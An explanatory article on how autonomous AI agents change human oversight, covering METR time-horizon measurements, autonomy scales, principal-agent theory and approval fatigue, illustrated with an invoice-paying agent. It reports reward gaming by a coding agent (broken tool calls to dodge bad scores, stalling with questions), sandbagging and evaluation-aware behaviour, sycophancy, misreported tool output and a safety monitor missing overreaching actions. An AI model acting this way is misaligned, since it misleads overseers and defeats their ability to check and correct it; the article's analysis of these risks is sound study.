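# Will autonomous AI agents change the relationship between people and AI? The competing expert views

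## What AI agents are and what could change between them and people

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by choosing and taking actions with tools such as a web browser, a file system, an email account or a company's accounting software. Most current agents run on large language models, the same kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT. But an agent also acts outside the conversation, for example by changing a file, sending a message or moving money.

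Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without settling on one meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which stresses the result. Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which stresses control over the method. A program that looks up one fact through a search tool and a program that works through a month of bookkeeping can both be called agents, so general claims about agents need some care.

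Businesses and public bodies began deploying more agents built on language models in late 2023. Some experts think this changes the relationship between people and AI, while others think it mostly exposes faults that better engineering will remove.

### From answering to acting

An office manager with thirty supplier invoices to settle by the end of the month could use a chat model or an agent. With a chat model, the manager pastes in the invoices, asks which ones are due, reads the list the model returns and makes the payments in the accounting software. The manager can catch a mistake in the list before paying anything. With an agent, the manager writes "pay this month's supplier invoices", and the agent searches the inbox, reads the attachments, compares them with the purchase orders and schedules the payments.

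A language model on its own only produces text, so a surrounding program has to turn that text into action. Engineers call this program a scaffold, a term used in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The scaffold sends the model the manager's instruction, a description of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model outputs a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and gives it the details it needs, for example to search the inbox for November invoices. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the record. The model then receives the longer record and chooses the next action, such as opening an attachment, looking up the matching order or scheduling a payment. The cycle stops when the model outputs that the task is complete, or when the scaffold reaches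 a limit on time or text.

In an ordinary program, a developer sets the order of the steps. *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, explains that in a multi-step agent, the developer supplies the broad functions while the system controls which of them to use, when and how. Nobody can therefore tell in advance what the agent will do with, say, the thirtieth invoice it processes. If the model misreads a supplier's name early on, the error stays in the record and later choices build on it. Hugging Face warns that finding and repairing such cascading errors can take up the time the agent saved.

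### Ability and permission

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Writers on the subject shift between two meanings of the word. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as the ability to operate without outside guidance. Hugging Face treats it as control that people give up, on a scale from programs in which the model does not affect which steps run to agents that write and run new code.

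An agent's ability to act alone depends mainly on its model and scaffold, while the permission people give it depends on settings, passwords and habits. A company may give a very capable agent read-only access to its accounts, so the agent can prepare every payment but make none. Another company may give a mediocre agent the full banking login, and that agent is probably the more dangerous of the two. An agent's ability rises when a developer releases a better model, whether or not the customer asked for one, while its permission changes when somebody alters a setting or stops reading its requests.

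Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to make some of the decisions in it. People who delegate usually want to keep some human oversight, meaning the ability to monitor, correct, stop or reverse what the system does. Two arrangements are common. With a human in the loop, a person must take part in or approve an action before it happens. For example, the scaffold pauses at each payment, shows the manager the supplier and the amount, and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In this case, the payments go out without waiting for approval, and the manager follows a running log and can press a button to stop them.

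While a manager in the loop is at lunch, the agent pays no suppliers, but with a manager on the loop it pays them all, including the one that sent a fraudulent invoice. Watching protects the company only if the manager notices the problem in time and the bank can still reverse the payment. Those conditions are hard to meet because agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as METR reports. Many offices would mix the arrangements, for example by requiring approval only above a certain sum.

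### Four questions about the relationship

The "relationship" between a person and a piece of software is a vague idea, so it is easier to discuss as four questions: who decides, who checks, who depends on whom, and who is responsible for the result. All four apply to the invoices.

Suppose an AI agent is processing invoices and one comes in forty dollars above the purchase order. A bookkeeper might pay it, hold it or call the supplier. The manager's instructions do not cover the case, so the agent decides what to do. Delegating a task hands over many small decisions like this, often unintentionally, and users do not always know how much they have delegated. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how extensively an agent might act, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

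Agents also change how people check work. A manager who pays invoices by hand checks them along the way, because it is hard to type in an amount without looking at it. Once an agent makes the payments, checking becomes a separate task that someone has to find time for, and it means reading a log of perhaps two hundred actions. This work may not shrink in proportion to the agent's errors. In a note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) points out that an AI needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so that each intervention takes more labour.

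An agent and the people who use it depend on each other, and the balance can shift over time. In the first month, the agent depends on the office for its access, its instructions and the knowledge that one supplier tends to bill twice. Two years later, the bookkeeper who knew about that supplier may have left, and nobody may remember how to close the month's books by hand. The office then depends on the agent, and on the company that sells it, without ever having decided to.

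When the fraudulent invoice is paid, somebody has to answer for it and bear the loss. The agent can't repay the money or be fired. The manager who wrote the instruction, the colleague who may have approved the payment, the software firm that built the scaffold and the AI developer that trained the model can each blame one of the others.

The answers can change independently. For example, a company can remain formally responsible for every payment, and even have a person sign each one, while no longer being able in practice to tell a good payment from a bad one.

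### Where agents stand in late 2026

How pressing these questions are depends partly on how much agents can do, and the most widely cited measure of that is METR's time horizon. It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to finish it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt many of its tasks, and for most tasks it averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks, several times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

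p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of completing it and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Demanding more reliability shortens the horizon considerably. If β were 1, the agent would reach an 80% chance only on tasks a quarter as long as h.

When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it noted that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It also reported a roughly sixfold rise in the nine months after it introduced the measure in March 2025, which is a faster pace of one doubling about every three and a half months. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under 2 hours to more than 20. By May 2026 the best models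 were becoming too capable for the tasks, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newer evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They described the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

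Progress is less clear on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR now rates newer models "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, Newsroom America reports.

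A time horizon of ten hours means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people ten hours. Agents usually work much faster than people, so the figure does not show how long an agent works unattended. Nor can a manager assume that an agent will handle any task shorter than its horizon. Some failures are highly predictable, while others are not. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. METR notes that where errors are serious and hard to spot, a task may need a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating, and that present task suites are too small to measure horizons at a 99% success rate.

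The tasks are also better defined than most office work, with full instructions and a clear test of success. METR compares the person in its measurements to a new hire or freelancer, who lacks an experienced employee's background knowledge. In earlier follow-up work, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required a model to operate a computer by sight. These tasks resemble work in accounting software more closely than programming tasks do. The chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, although people have cited it in support of claims about both.

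The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could alter the doubling time, but there was no data to test this. Equal multiples of task length are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

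Agents appear less capable in evidence from actual workplaces. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough because the extrapolation starts from a general capability index, not from METR's own test runs. The direction of the gap is easier to trust because it agrees with a separate test at the research group Epoch AI. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met the group's standard for employees on tasks from its own work.

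The measurements show that agents can do long stretches of well-specified technical work and are improving quickly, but remain uneven on the less clearly defined tasks that make up most office work. They don't show how much permission people will give agents, or how giving it will affect people. There are four main positions on these questions. The first is that every gain in autonomy weakens the people who are supposed to oversee the agent, a concern that led Hugging Face to recommend against developing fully autonomous agents. The second is that society as a whole will grow so dependent on agents that people lose the power to steer them. The third, held by many engineers, is that current failures are ordinary technical faults, which better models, testing and safeguards will reduce until agents are dependable tools. The fourth is that the outcome will depend on institutions and product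 design, as lawmakers, employers and developers choose which decisions stay with people.

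## How researchers describe the move from tool to delegate

Much of the disagreement about agents is over what people think they are doing when they hand an agent their invoices. They may see themselves as supervising a machine, like an operator in a control room, or as giving work to a subordinate. Some researchers add that people who talk to an assistant every day have something like a social relationship with it. These descriptions come from older fields with their own concerns, and they lead to different advice about where a person should stay involved.

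### Supervising a machine

The oldest description, supervisory control, comes from engineers who study how people work with automated equipment. The person oversees the process instead of steering it directly. In one version, the machine runs by itself while the person checks it occasionally and adjusts it when something seems wrong. In another, the machine carries out an instruction, reports the result and waits for the next instruction, which is close to how many AI agents work now.

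According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, later automation scales for cars and AI derive from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. At level one, the person does everything. At level five, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level ten, it decides everything and ignores the person.

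A single scale of automation is too coarse for most jobs, because a machine may do one part of a job alone and leave another to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each function to a different level. In an office, software could collect every invoice, match it to an order and suggest whether to pay, while the manager makes the bank transfer.

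Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it. They judged a design first by its effects on the person, including mental workload, complacency, skill loss, and situation awareness (the person's grasp of what the system is doing, why, and what will happen next). Their secondary criteria were the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Tests of AI agents usually focus instead on whether the agent finished the task.

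Critics of the ten levels objected that on a single scale, every gain in automation counts as a loss of human control and full automation looks like the goal. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

The four functions are also hard to separate in AI agents. In a control room, the designer knows which instrument gathers data and which component acts on it. An agent built on a language model makes decisions even while gathering information, such as which emails to open. A manager who keeps the decision to pay may still decide badly because the agent never opened the supplier's email warning about a fraud.

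### Scales for AI agents

Researchers have since built scales for AI agents in particular, and the results depend heavily on what they chose to grade. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade how much of a program's course the model controls. Their five levels are:

- **Simple processor:** the program only displays or stores what the model outputs.
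- **Router:** the model picks between paths that a developer has written, for example by sorting mail into invoices and everything else.
- **Tool call:** people determine which functions the program performs, and the model determines how, for example by choosing the supplier and month to search for.
- **Multi-step agent:** the model also controls which functions run, in what order, and when to stop.
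- **Fully autonomous agent:** the model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues work at Hugging Face, and the top level is the one that the company recommends against developing.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision, so a developer could build a version for each role from the same model and tools. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the available tools. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

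The two scales can rank the same product differently. In Mitchell and colleagues' scheme, an invoice agent is a multi-step agent whether the manager approves every payment or none, because the model controls the sequence of steps either way. Feng and colleagues place those two arrangements on different levels. A coding agent that writes and runs its own programs, but asks a programmer before each run, seems to belong at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale even though its user is closely involved. However, they specify code "beyond predefined constraints", which would probably exclude many such products. "Fully autonomous" can therefore mean an agent that writes its own code or an agent whose user can only watch it and switch it off, so people who argue about whether to allow such agents may be discussing different things.

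The compendium by Lassiter and Bent lists Feng and colleagues' scale alongside three others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the levels of driving automation to grade an agent by the range of tasks it can perform without oversight. Morris and colleagues grade the AI's role, which rises from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has four levels, in which the system only recommends actions, acts with a human in the loop, acts with a human on the loop, or acts with no human involvement.

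All four treat autonomy as a matter of degree, with less human involvement at higher levels. They disagree about whether autonomy has to rise with ability. Morris and colleagues expect higher levels to become possible as AI grows more capable, while Feng and colleagues argue that a very capable agent can still be designed to consult its user before every action.

Researchers also use the same terms differently. In Morris and colleagues' scale, the consultant is an AI that takes part only when a person calls on it, while in Feng and colleagues' scale it is the person, whom the agent asks for advice while leading the work. A "consultant-level" agent could therefore mean either arrangement. Morris and colleagues also reserve the word "agent" for fully autonomous AI, so most products that companies now sell as agents would not qualify.

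Researchers keep proposing new scales. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines another five levels, numbered zero to four, and relates them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten. However, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts Feng and colleagues' five roles unchanged and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. This single adoption is only weak evidence that researchers are converging on the user's role as the basis for such scales.

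It is also unclear how to check which level an agent is on. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, evaluators repeat the test with a user who can approve or reject actions, then with one who can also give advice, and so on. The agent's level is the one with the least human involvement at which it reaches the threshold. But an agent may need help either because its designers made it stop and ask or because its model is weak, and the test does not distinguish between these causes. For example, an incompetent agent with no approval steps would fail the first round and miss the highest level, even though it would pay invoices in an office without any human involvement.

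### One invoice in five roles

Suppose a supplier sends a $1,240 invoice for a $1,200 order, with a new bank account number on it. Somebody has to decide whether the account is genuine, whether to accept the extra $40, when to pay, and whether to release the money. Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with an agent that researches an economic question. The table applies the same roles to this invoice.

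| Manager's role | What the agent does | What reaches the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Looks up the order or fills in a form when the manager asks | All four decisions |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work, such as matching the invoice to the order | The plan, the division of work and any decision the manager keeps, such as checking the new account; the manager can edit or take over any step |
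| Consultant | Plans and carries out the whole job, with questions along the way | Requests for knowledge or preferences, such as whether this supplier usually adds a delivery charge |
| Approver | Accepts the forty dollars, treats the account as genuine and picks a date | A request to approve a payment of 1,240 dollars to this account |
| Observer | Pays the invoice | No decisions; the manager can read a log and shut the agent down |

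The manager loses direct control of the work when their role changes from collaborator to consultant. A collaborator can open the payment form and correct the amount, while a consultant may have to message the agent to ask for the correction and wait for it to act.

The change from consultant to approver is easier to miss because the agent stops and asks in both roles. A consultant is asked, "The invoice is forty dollars over, what would you like to do?" and can answer that the supplier always does this and someone should ring them. An approver sees a payment that is ready to go and can accept or reject it. The agent has already made the choices behind the payment, and a manager who doesn't know that the account number is new has no particular reason to ask about it. Both roles keep a human in the loop, but the approver signs off on decisions they may never have considered.

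The approver role also depends on someone defining which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues suggest that users could specify these in advance, and note that an agent may find it hard to recognise which actions are consequential. If an office requires approval only for payments above 5,000 dollars, the agent pays smaller invoices without asking, and the manager, though officially an approver, is only an observer of those payments.

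Feng and colleagues think the right level depends on the task. They think the operator role suits expert work where mistakes have serious consequences, and the approver role suits tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They see a case for the observer role where human involvement would make the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world. Supplier payments don't fit neatly into any of these categories, because most are routine but a few are expensive frauds.

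### Principals and agents

The scales describe how work passes between a person and an agent, but not why delegation might go wrong. Economists and lawyers have studied that problem for much longer, in delegation between people. They call the party who delegates the principal and the party who acts on the principal's behalf the agent, a use of the word unrelated to software. The agent usually knows things the principal doesn't and may want different things. Economists call the resulting losses, together with the cost of instructing and monitoring the agent, "agency costs."

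In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies this theory and the common law of agency to AI. He treats alignment, or how closely an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, as a new form of the principal-agent problem.

Hidden information causes trouble before and after the work. An office can't be sure in advance that a general-purpose agent will handle its credit notes, just as an employer can't be sure how good a job candidate is. Afterwards, a correct payment looks the same whether the agent checked the bank account or was lucky. The common law requires a human agent to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal important facts that the agent knows or should know. Kolt points out that this duty is hard to apply to AI agents, because what an AI system "knows" is still an open scientific question.

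Authority is a problem even when the agent is honest. Instructions leave gaps, such as what to do about the extra forty dollars, and writing instructions that covered every such case would take longer than making the payments. The law requires human agents to interpret instructions reasonably and, in some circumstances, to ask for clarification. Kolt suggests that developers might train AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often. This would help with the invoice, but answering each question would use up some of the time the manager hoped to save.

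Kolt is more cautious about loyalty. Self-interest is the main reason human agents fail their principals, and he finds only limited, though growing, evidence of anything similar in AI agents. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, likewise think that most current agents have no hidden agenda, but they cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests or behaved differently when they detected an evaluation. Even an agent with no interests of its own may serve someone other than its user. Kolt observes that private companies build the most advanced agents for profit, and that by default these agents lack the single-minded loyalty that the law expects of a human agent.

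The usual remedies work poorly for AI agents. A company can tie a director's pay to its profits, but an AI agent has no use for a bonus. Developers could program agents to care about their own resources, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the same conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Incentives may also address the wrong problem, since an AI agent often fails because an unfamiliar task is beyond its ability.

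Monitoring also gets harder. Agents act quickly and in large numbers, and an office often delegates a task because nobody there has the time or skill to do it. Kolt doubts that human oversight alone can be enough for systems built to outperform humans. Other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents.

The principal-agent frame is more useful for identifying problems than for solving them. It explains why more detailed instructions do not always solve the problem, and why checking takes time and effort. Its remedies assume an agent who can lose a job, a reputation or some money. The frame also assumes that principals know what they want, which is not always true of people who use AI.

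Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, try to adapt delegation to AI. They stress that delegating assigns responsibility as well as authority. How much to hand over should depend on the task, and two of the features they list matter particularly for invoices. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result, and reversibility is how far someone can undo it. An agent's draft email to the supplier is easy to read and delete, while a payment to a fraudulent account is hard to spot and may be impossible to recover. They recommend dividing a task until someone can check each part, so the office might make "confirm the new account number with the supplier" a separate job with its own proof of completion.

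Tomašev and colleagues also consider chains of delegation. The office's agent may pass a foreign invoice to a currency agent at another company, which may use a third agent to make the transfer. The manager can't reasonably audit all of them. They propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. So far this is only a proposal, and an agent that accepted liability would need a company or an insurer behind it to pay.

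### People as managers

On a hopeful reading, agents let ordinary workers set a goal and have others carry it out, which only senior staff used to be able to do. Most managers can't do every job in their department, but few people think a manager with twenty good employees has less power than one who works alone. An office manager who no longer types in payments could spend the time negotiating better terms with suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues write that an agent could be a "force multiplier" for a team's collective agency, and they locate human agency in how people set up the workflow and how much autonomy they grant for each task.

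The reading is plausible, but it depends on how many agents one person can manage well, which organisation theorists call the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to find out how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate. They expect the number to vary with the task.

When agents ask fewer questions, a manager can run more of them but is less involved in each one's work. Suppose each agent asks six questions an hour, and each question takes the manager two minutes to answer. Five agents then fill the whole hour. If each agent asks only one question an hour, the manager can run thirty, but five out of six decisions that used to reach the manager no longer do. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the manager has moved from consultant towards observer.

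Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert report in *Reckoning with AI Agents* that participants at a 2025 Oxford symposium thought much of an agent's usefulness comes from its autonomy, and that rigidly requiring a human in the loop often defeats the purpose. At some point the user has to delegate and trust the agent, and the risks grow from that point.

Managers also rely on employees to object to bad instructions. A bookkeeper, for example, might refuse to pay an invoice that looks wrong, even when the manager is in a hurry. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an AI agent may be reluctant to challenge a request because of sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. Replacing the bookkeeper with an agent that only follows instructions would remove this check, and the manager might mistake the lack of an objection for agreement.

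Not everyone will be the manager, because AI systems can also delegate to people. Ride-hailing and logistics companies already use software to assign tasks to workers and measure their performance. Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing literature that links these systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks. The same technology could give office managers more power while leaving delivery drivers with less.

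### The assistant as a social partner

A third group of researchers doubts that a person's aims are fixed before the work begins, at least with assistants that people talk to every day. Supervision and delegation both assume fixed aims. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant as an agent that uses ordinary language to plan and carry out actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. They argue that alignment involves four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant can therefore go wrong by favoring its developer over the user, or the user over everyone else.

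Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that people's preferences and perceptions change through repeated interaction with an AI system, so developers can't simply measure what users want and build a system to provide it. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean how well a system behaves within the social and psychological relationship it helps create. One of their concerns is "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to win short-term approval or engagement in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. For example, a model trained on user ratings might learn to flatter, because people rate flattery highly.

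This could matter even for invoices. After two years of friendly and mostly correct help, a manager may approve a payment because questioning it feels unnecessary or slightly rude. The manager's idea of a good explanation may also have moved closer to the kind the assistant gives. The manager would still be classed as an approver on a supervision scale, and a principal-agent analysis might reveal no conflict of interest.

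The social frame fits companions and personal assistants much better than an agent that processes invoices overnight and never chats with anyone. Lassiter and Bent note that Morris and colleagues associate digital companions with parasocial relationships, which are one-sided attachments like those that fans form with celebrities. The frame does not require the AI to have feelings or intentions, because a person can become attached to a system, and change because of it, either way. Participants at the Oxford symposium were divided on whether AI has feelings or intentions, and Mitchell and colleagues are sceptical.

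Tomašev and colleagues want agents in human teams to understand social roles, know when to interrupt and be assertive enough to challenge a mistake. Those qualities would make an agent a better colleague, but they would probably also make people more inclined to trust it when it is wrong. Developers who take the social frame seriously therefore face an awkward design choice.

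## The view that autonomy weakens the people who oversee it

Companies that deploy agents usually promise that a person will oversee them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an agent wears down the attention and skill needed to do it. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer." Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, and Passi works at Data & Society, a research institute. Their position paper includes no new experiment. It connects decades of research on automation to current agents, so the strength of its argument depends on the studies it cites and on how well they apply.

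They still think people should oversee agents. A person who reads only an agent's final output will miss some of its errors, and developers can't test every possible sequence of actions in advance, so someone has to judge the actions while the agent is working. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to spot anomalies, override the system and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi object that such rules list what an overseer must do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at every decision.

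### The ironies of automation

The argument dates back at least to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which examined the automation of industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can. The operator still has to do whatever the engineers could not automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process in a few smooth steps, but after a long period of only watching, they may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced operator does. Takeovers also happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than normal running does. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never learn the work. Manual operators also used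 to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, which someone called to an emergency has no time to do.

Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Engineers can add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator faces another problem, which is that companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment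 in operator training.

Some of this applies only loosely to an office. The hardest cases in the paper are processes that nobody can simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and a company can usually pause an invoice agent for an afternoon. But an office manager is in one way worse off than a plant operator, whose control panel can show the correct temperature next to the actual one. No display shows the correct decision about an invoice that is forty dollars too high.

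### How overseeing an agent wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi begin with the double role of a person who uses an agent. A manager who starts an invoice agent wants the invoices paid but also has to protect the company from the agent's mistakes, whereas a plant operator's job is just to watch the plant. Each request for approval interrupts the manager's own work, which gives the manager a reason to say yes.

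The manager also has too much to read. To judge one payment properly, they may need the agent's plan, the documents it opened, the tools it called, the inputs it gave them and its written reasoning. Parts of that record may be misleading, because models sometimes invent tools or misreport what a tool returned, and their written reasoning does not always reflect what drove their actions.

Even with a perfectly honest record, a manager may not have enough time to review it. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 400 actions a day and the manager spends 20 seconds on each. Reviewing them would take about 2 hours 13 minutes, and ten such agents would need more than 22 hours of approvals a day. A manager who did nothing else for eight hours could give each of the 4,000 actions about seven seconds, enough to read a supplier's name and an amount but not to open the purchase order. The time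 needed grows in proportion to the number of actions, and agents can take more actions much more easily than managers can read faster.

People who have to approve many requests gradually stop paying attention and approve them automatically, which is called approval fatigue. Most requests are harmless, so a quick yes usually turns out fine and becomes a habit. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that a rare dangerous request requires slow, careful thinking, and people do not easily switch to that from fast, habitual thinking in the middle of a task.

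Approval requests often give people little help in judging what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

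Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people and doesn't show any one person getting tired. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts. Still, approval fatigue would produce such a decline. The starting figure may be more worrying, because it suggests that most testers weren't really checking even before they had much reason to be tired.

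People who only approve an agent's work also lose situation awareness, meaning their understanding of what is going on in that work. They learn much less about a job by watching it done than by doing it themselves. After a year of approvals, the office manager may know how many invoices the agent paid but not which suppliers changed their bank details. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

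The last step is the loss of skill. A bookkeeper who no longer closes the books may forget how to recognize a wrong entry, and a new bookkeeper may never learn. Decades of research into automation support the earlier steps, but the evidence that AI erodes skill is newer and comes mostly from uses other than agents, such as doctors performing colonoscopies and students writing essays with AI assistance.

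### Reviewing only a sample

An office with ten agents could review one action in ten at random, which would bring the work back down to 2 hours 13 minutes. This is a good way to find repeated mistakes. If 1% of the 4,000 actions contain the same error, a random sample of 400 has a better than 98% chance of including at least one of them. But a single payment to a fraudster has only a one in ten chance of being sampled, and even then the money may already be gone if the manager reviews the sample in the evening.

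The company could instead send the manager only the riskiest actions, such as payments to new bank accounts. This is a better use of the same hours, but something has to decide which actions are risky, and the manager never sees the ones it misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check in which a second language model blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest go ahead without the user's approval. In Anthropic's early tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of the actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. Bainbridge's worry that nobody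 will notice when an alarm has failed applies here too.

Selected cases also take longer to review. A manager who reviews one payment in a hundred hasn't seen the emails and earlier decisions that led to it, and has to piece them together each time. Forty such cases at five minutes each would take 3 hours 20 minutes, longer than approving each of one agent's actions at 20 seconds apiece.

### When careless approvals become training data

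Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think the damage to the person could spread to the agent through training. Developers commonly train language models with human feedback. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to get higher predicted ratings. Developers can also collect feedback from ordinary use, for example by counting how often users approve an agent's proposals.

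An alert manager approves a payment because it is correct, while a tired one approves it because the summary is confident and easy to skim. If the developer counts both approvals as successes, training will favour confident, skimmable summaries, which make it easier to approve without reading. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approval as a stand-in for correct work but approval doesn't always mean the work is correct. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call this a "potential" feedback loop, which is accurate because the evidence covers only parts of it.

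Some companies train their models on users' reactions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its code-suggestion model on which suggestions users accept or reject. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar method for the company's coding agent, Composer. Cursor turns users' responses into reward signals and can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours.

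Composer learned to exploit flaws in this scoring. Cursor discarded examples with broken tool calls, so Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the scoring did not penalize it for code it had not written. Cursor found both problems and changed the scoring.

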